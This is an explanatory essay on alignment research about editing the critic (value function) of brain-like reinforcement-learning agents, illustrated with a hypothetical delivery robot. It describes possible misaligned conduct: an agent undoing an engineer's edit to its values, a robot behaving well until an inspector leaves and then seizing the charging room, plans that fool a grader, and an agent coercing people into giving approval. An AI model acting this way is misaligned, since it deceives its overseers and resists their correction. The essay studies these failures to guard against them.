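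In the linear model, however, the edit could undo a learned exception. Suppose "helping" has a value of 1 and "only imagining it" has a value of −1, so a daydream about helping scores 0. If the engineer raises the value of "helping" to 10, the daydream scores 9. Further training on real rewards could correct this, but it could also pull the value of "helping" back down.

### The heroin exchange

Another commenter doubted that the critic contains what a person wants. Heroin would strongly excite the commenter's reward system, but the commenter neither wants it nor plans to get it. On this view, the commenter learned this aversion over a lifetime, and it is stored in the actor. Anyone who extracted only the reward circuitry would wrongly conclude that the commenter valued heroin.

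Herd thinks the critic is very much involved in the decision to avoid heroin, because it gives a very low value to the addict's life that people expect to follow. The two are partly talking about different things, because the commenter's "reward circuitry" is closer to a reward function than to a critic. Suppose a dose gives 10 points and then costs 1 point at each of the next 30 steps. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its value is

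$$10 - \sum_{k=1}^{30} 0.95^k \approx -4.9.$$

A critic that had learned about addiction would score the plan at −4.9. If neither the critic nor the world model predicted the later harms, the score would be 10. Herd similarly says that someone who doesn't think about the consequences will decide based on the expectation that heroin will be awesome.

This answers the example, but the commenter is right about habits. Herd agrees that the actor controls much of behaviour, and that the critic may play no part in a habitual action until the action is over. He maintains that the critic is still in charge, "minus generalization errors", because it trained the actor. Those errors can be large. In the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, while the actor kept running through it.

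The effect of editing a critic therefore depends on whether the agent uses it to choose actions, as TD-MPC2 does and Dreamer does not. A brain-like agent would probably plan some actions and take others from habit, so the robot might plan its route with the new value but still drop parcels in the lobby out of habit.

The commenter also points out that some of a critic's values serve only to lead the agent towards something else. Evolution gave people drives that lead them to useful habits of mind, but people need not value each step for its own sake. An engineer who listed everything the critic scores highly would mix such steps with the agent's lasting goals. Herd accepts that the critic represents adult values only after much learning. He thinks the key question is whether engineers can reprogram it once the actor and world model have learned enough.

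### Are values part of the world model?

Byrnes discussed heroin with another researcher, who thinks the brain learns a world model that explains its past rewards, and that values are a hidden variable in that model. On this view, the model can represent heroin as triggering reward without being valuable, much as a person can know that holding a match under a thermometer does not warm the room.

Byrnes asks how the brain's decision-making machinery would find the right variable in a model learned from scratch, and what would happen if the model contained no such variable. He believes the world model is in the cortex and the value function is separate, in the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. An adult's world model may include a description of her values, but he compares that description to her mental picture of her arm, which isn't the arm itself.

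The other researcher partly changed position. People sometimes knowingly act against their values, so their own estimate of those values cannot be what drives their decisions from moment to moment. The researcher still thinks that part of the world model has built-in structure for representing values.

If Byrnes is right, the edit can change the robot's decisions without updating its description of itself. The robot might carry parcels upstairs while still reporting that it cares most about saving effort, so asking it about its goals would be a poor test of the edit. The risk is greater if values belong to the world model, because an agent that noticed the conflict could regard its old values as its real ones and try to undo the edit.

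### Rats that suddenly want salt

Both proposals assume that an agent can immediately change how it values something, without trial and error. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan observed such a change in rats, in an experiment that Byrnes describes in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*. Rats that had never lacked salt learned to avoid a lever that appeared just before they received an unpleasantly salty solution. After the researchers depleted the rats' sodium, the rats eagerly approached the lever, although they had not yet tasted salt in this state.

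*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) discusses an earlier experiment with the same safeguard: the rats could not taste salt while sodium-depleted until after the test. In related studies, sodium-depleted rats drank sour or bitter liquids that researchers had once mixed with salt, even when the liquids no longer contained salt.

A critic that stored only one number for the lever could not change like this, because the number would stay low until the rat had a new experience. One explanation is that a learned cue's appeal depends on the animal's bodily state, an idea that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces to the psychologist Frederick Toates. In the simplest version, the lever's value is the expected saltiness multiplied by the current appetite for salt. If the appetite changes from −1 to 1, the cue changes from unpleasant to attractive.

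Byrnes's explanation divides the brain into two parts. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the learning subsystem builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem is mostly fixed by genes. In Byrnes's account, the rat's critic still predicts something bad when the lever appears. A separate learned predictor signals that salt is coming, and the steering subsystem, which detects the lack of sodium, overrides the critic.

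The experiment supports the idea that behaviour can quickly follow a new valuation without retraining. It doesn't show that raising one learned value would have this effect, because if Byrnes is right, the critic's estimate had not changed when the rats went to the lever. The rats also had an inborn mechanism for salt, and no comparable mechanism exists for human flourishing.

Salt may be a special case even among foods. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt lowered rats' dopamine activity below normal. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. The researchers know of no other food that can be either a punishment or a reward depending on what the body needs.

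In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), which replaces his earlier essay on the rats, Byrnes compares the result with experiments that seem to contradict it, in which animals adjust a learned action to a new bodily state only after experiencing the reward in that state. Animals therefore do not always revalue a reward instantly, even when it meets a basic need. Engineers can write a new value directly into an artificial critic, but they would have to test whether the agent's plans and habits changed to match.

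### Turner's argument against plan graders

The engineer who made the robot value helping has to rely on the robot's concept of helping. Suppose the robot thinks of a third plan, playing recordings of grateful customers, which activates the concept at 0.95 and takes 0.6 units of effort. Before the edit, this plan would have scored −0.25, less than leaving the parcel in the lobby. After the edit, it scores 8.3, more than carrying the parcel upstairs. The edit multiplied everything the concept contributes to a plan's score by ten, including the effect of its errors.

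Alex Turner argues that engineers should avoid any design in which an actor searches for plans that a grader will rate highly. He compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that people will not train a grader that holds up against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

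In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner describes values as many small influences on decisions. Someone's liking for candy might consist of thousands of rules, such as reaching for candy when she sees it and is hungry. Without a few of those rules, she would still like candy about as much, so her values don't have to be perfect. She also isn't trying to make the rules fire as strongly as possible. An agent that wants diamonds and can think about its own thinking would avoid ideas likely to fool it, because being fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds.

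Byrnes similarly argues that an agent that values the moon would reject a plan to convince itself that a paper circle is the moon, because it would judge the plan by its current values.

Whether this protects an agent with an edited critic depends on how the agent plans. TD-MPC2 and LeCun's proposed agent adjust their actions to improve a score. Neither has a step for deciding that a line of search is likely to mislead it, though a brain-like agent might. Turner's own rough code starts with an empty plan, generates changes and accepts those that increase the predicted number of diamonds. A learned component still rates each change, so much of the protection has to come from which changes the agent considers.

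Turner stresses that engineers cannot simply swap the part of an agent that rates plans, because the agent's past goals also shaped which plans it thinks of. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman, for example, have learned different things because of their goals, so they think of different plans as well as rating them differently. This limits critic editing, because the edited robot would still generate the plans of a robot that wanted to save effort. Jinke He and colleagues found a related limit in MuZero, whose world model was least accurate about behaviour that the agent rarely chose.

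A commenter replied to Turner that instilling values can go wrong just as grading can. If people mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an agent for the plan that produced them, the agent may learn to value pictures. Considering only two or three plans doesn't protect against failure either, unless someone can explain how the agent came up with them. The commenter added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent cannot find its errors.

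Turner answered that an agent can tolerate small differences in its values, whereas one badly overrated plan can ruin a search over all plans. The commenter agreed that an agent could lose one of its many rules without harm, but argued that an agent that valued pictures would pursue them with all its intelligence. That objection is especially strong against critic editing because it makes one concept far more important than the rest.

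### Can the edited concept survive strong search?

This depends on the kind of errors the concept makes. Suppose a plan's score is its true benefit plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then has a true benefit of about 2.3 on average, and the highest-scoring of a million has about 3.4. On average, half of the winning score is error, but searching more plans still finds better ones.

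Now suppose that one plan in 100,000 does no good but scores 100. A search through 1,000 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a plan, while a search through a million will almost certainly include one and choose it. Ordinary tests could easily miss errors this rare. Byrnes describes the concept of human flourishing as a loose bundle of associations, so there is little reason to assume that all its errors are small. KataGo's errors were also concentrated in unusual positions, and they remained after several rounds of repair.

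An agent may also defend a faulty concept. In a comment on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, a reader points out that someone who knows the moon only as a white circle overhead might be satisfied with a paper one. If told that the moon is really a distant rock, he would judge this correction by his existing values, under which the paper circle is a moon and is much easier to protect. The process that keeps a good value from turning into self-deception can therefore also prevent a bad value from improving.

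### Would the critic expose a deceptive plan?

Herd hopes the critic would give engineers a clear reading of how strongly the agent will pursue whatever it is thinking about, but the score alone does not show why the agent likes a plan. Suppose the robot is considering two plans for the day of an inspection. The honest plan activates "helping" at 0.6, which gives a score of 6. In the other, the robot behaves well until the inspector leaves and then takes over the charging room. This plan also scores 6, with 1 point from helping and 5 from control of the power supply.

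With a linear critic, the engineer could list each concept's contribution to the score and notice the 5 points for power. This would be an advantage over seeing only the robot's behaviour. However, she would need to know what each concept represents, and the score from a deeper critic network might not separate neatly into contributions from each concept.

Even a complete list could miss the deception. If the robot imagines only the next hour, it behaves well in front of the inspector in both plans. The critic's long-term value for being trusted could include the benefit of taking the charging room later. An honest robot would value trust too, because people give more deliveries to robots they trust. To tell the two apart, the engineer would have to run the world model past the end of the inspection and see what the robot planned to do with that trust.

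The possibility of deception also influenced Byrnes's choice of concept. He decided against "I am being corrigible and helpful" ("corrigible" means willing to accept correction), partly because engineers would have to identify the concept while the agent was sincerely being helpful, and they could not tell from its actions whether it was sincere. He compares the agent to someone locked in a neighbour's basement who pretends not to be trying to escape whenever the neighbour is watching.

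One commenter suggested that an agent's pretense of friendliness might take control of the system behind it, for example by keeping the agent in situations where the pretense continues. Byrnes doubts this, since the prisoner would not try to erase her wish to escape just because she was pretending not to have it. If engineers could watch an agent edit itself and understand every change, they could tell a friendly agent from a deceptive one. But he thinks that people with such tools would no longer worry about deception.

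### A second planner inside the world model

Inspecting the critic could also miss one of the system's goals, because the world model might contain its own planner with a goal that the critic does not represent. Byrnes considers this unlikely. Programmers would design the world model to search for good predictions, and he thinks that would be a very inefficient way to find a complete planning agent, especially when the system already has a planner. He thinks the main danger is that every part works as designed and the ordinary planner carries out a plan to kill people because the critic scores it highly.

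Another researcher has described a more gradual route. An agent might learn that it makes better plans after asking itself what its goals are. The critic would then learn to assign high value to asking that question, and later to base its value estimates on the world model's assessment of whether a plan serves those goals. Eventually the critic might do little more than repeat that assessment, while the agent pursued goals that its world model stored as beliefs about the agent.

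Byrnes replies that thoughts about one's own goals get their value the same way any other thought does. If someone considers picking the lock on a cabinet to get the candy inside, the world model predicts whether the plan will work, and the critic determines whether candy is worth having. They disagree partly because the other researcher thinks a simple critic would be too crude to guide a very capable agent by itself.

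The gradual route would cause problems for critic editing even without a hidden planner. Suppose the robot's critic gives 20 points to any plan the world model labels "serves my goals", and the robot believes its goal is to save effort. Even after the edit to helping, leaving the parcel in the lobby would score 22.6, compared with 8 for carrying it upstairs. An engineer could look for this problem by testing plans in which the edited concept conflicts with the robot's beliefs about its goals.

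### From editing the critic to designing the reward

By the end of 2025, Byrnes had become more pessimistic about the edit. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he writes that it has severe problems, which may or may not be solvable. He particularly dislikes that it clashes with continuous learning and with the need to extend a concept to new situations. It would also give the agent a motivation system unlike any human's or animal's.

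Suppose the robot's rewards support a value of 1 for helping, and each update closes 1 per cent of the gap between the current value and 1. An edited value of 10 falls to 5.5 after 69 updates and to about 1.06 after 500. If the engineer freezes the critic, the value stays at 10, but the robot cannot learn to value anything new. Even with the critic frozen, the concept can change as the world model learns. Byrnes expects an agent to encounter possibilities that split "human flourishing" into parts, such as people altering themselves until they are barely human. His plan gives engineers no control over which part the agent would go on to value.

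Continuing to train the critic causes a different problem if the reward function is flawed. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that training tends to match an agent's motivations too closely to that function, including its mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, a capable agent might kidnap people and force them to approve. An agent whose critic stopped learning earlier might never acquire that motive. Byrnes now sees critic editing and reward design as points on a spectrum, and he has doubts about the whole spectrum.

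Most of his recent work is on the reward function. *Reward function design* (2025) summarises his progress and defines the terms he has developed. His main idea is to give an agent something like human social instincts, including compassion and a desire for approval, since at least some people with those instincts become wise and kind. He worries most that the instincts may have good effects only in someone who lives at human speed among people of roughly equal power. In a very powerful agent, the same drives might not lead to honesty or helpfulness.

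*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a later essay, examines this concern and two others. One is that the agent might care about the wrong set of beings. The other is that its desires for particular outcomes might, in the long run, overpower its desire to act honestly and helpfully. Byrnes believes an agent needs both kinds of desire, so engineers could not avoid that conflict by leaving one out.
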